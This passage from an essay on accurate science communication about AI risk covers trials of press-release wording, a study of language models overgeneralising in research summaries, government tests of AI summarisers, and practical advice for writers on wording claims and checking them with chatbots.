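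The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. Some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with a randomised trial. Nine press offices at journals, universities and funders supplied 312 press releases on health research. The researchers randomly chose whether to leave each release unchanged, adjust its headline and main claims to fit the strength of the evidence, add an explicit statement about whether the underlying study could show cause and effect, or make both changes.

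In the trial, releases assigned to adjusted headlines and claims got news coverage as often as the others (55% in both groups), although press officers often worry that a cautious release will get none. The comparison is uncertain enough that the adjustments could still modestly reduce coverage.

The effect on accuracy was less clear. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had assigned the release to be adjusted, and in 52% otherwise. The difference is small partly because press offices didn't always use the wording they were assigned. When Adams and colleagues compared the releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% and 32%. This second comparison isn't randomized, and the offices that accepted cautious wording may have differed in other ways. Its result still fits the earlier study, and together they make a good case that an accurate press release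 has little downside and probably helps.

These health stories came from institutions that mostly wanted to be accurate. An AI company's launch page or a campaign group's press release has other purposes, and the staff who write it may be happy with an exaggerated headline.

### Summaries by language models

A growing share of readers get their summaries from language models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific abstracts and articles, and counted how often a summary made a broader claim than the original.

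The researchers looked for three changes in the models' summaries. A model might drop the group that a result applied to, so that a finding about some patients became a finding about patients in general. It might change the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment was effective in this study" became "the treatment is effective". Or it might turn a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

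These changes would seriously distort a summary of AI risk research. For example, the 2025 laboratory trial of beginners was too small to settle whether AI helped them. A model that made all three changes could write, "AI does not help beginners make viruses, so stricter safeguards are unnecessary." Almost nothing in that confident sentence follows from the trial.

Some broad statements are acceptable, because a summary has to generalise somewhat to be short, and readers may understand that "is effective" means "was effective in the study". Newer models in the test tended to do worse than older ones, but developers have since replaced all of them, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use in late 2026. They are still a reason to check current models for the three changes before trusting them with this work.

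Governments already use AI to summarise documents. In January 2025 the UK government announced a set of AI tools for civil servants, including Redbox, which could summarise policy documents and help prepare briefings. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, tested Llama 2 in early 2024 by having it summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know that AI had written any of the summaries gave the AI summaries 47% of the available marks and those by ASIC staff 81%. They found that the AI summaries often missed nuance and context. Llama 2 was weak even by the standards of the time, so a current model would almost certainly score higher. The trial is more useful as an example of how a department should test a tool before relying on it, by comparing the tool with its own staff on its own documents.

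### What a writer can do

Writers can make some mistakes less likely when others report or shorten a summary. The most useful change is to build the condition into the claim. Putting a caveat in the same sentence helps, but an editor or a model can still cut everything after "although". In "AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws", the condition is the word "planted", which someone would have to remove deliberately. "Seven systems together" and "in a laboratory test" work the same way.

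Writers can also supply the sentence they want people to quote. Journalists need something short and striking, and if the writers don't provide it, somebody else will choose it. Chan and colleagues did write a striking sentence about the window for action, but it began with its condition, which was easy to cut off. They could instead have written, "An intelligence explosion may never happen, but if one begins, governments will have little time to react." Either half would still be true if a headline writer quoted it alone, though the two belong together. The press release should include such a sentence, and its headline should be no stronger than that sentence.

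Before publishing, it is worth having several models summarise the text. The writer could ask three chatbots that the intended readers are likely to use for one sentence for a minister, and then for three bullet points. Answers vary, so the writer makes each request five times, each time in a new conversation, which gives 30 short summaries. The writer then counts how many of them keep each important condition, such as "planted" or "together". If ten of the 30 drop one, the wording probably needs to change. If people will read the report in other languages, a few of the requests should be for a translation, which a speaker of the language can check for mistakes like the "information explosion".

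This takes about an hour and gives only a rough guide, because models change and people may ask them different questions. Nobody should put a confidential draft into a public chatbot, so a government department would need an approved system.

The test also can't find errors already in the text. A chatbot that summarised the International AI Safety Report perfectly would repeat its mistaken claim that one agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities. To catch such errors, someone other than the author has to open the cited source for each number in the summary and check who did what, and out of how many.
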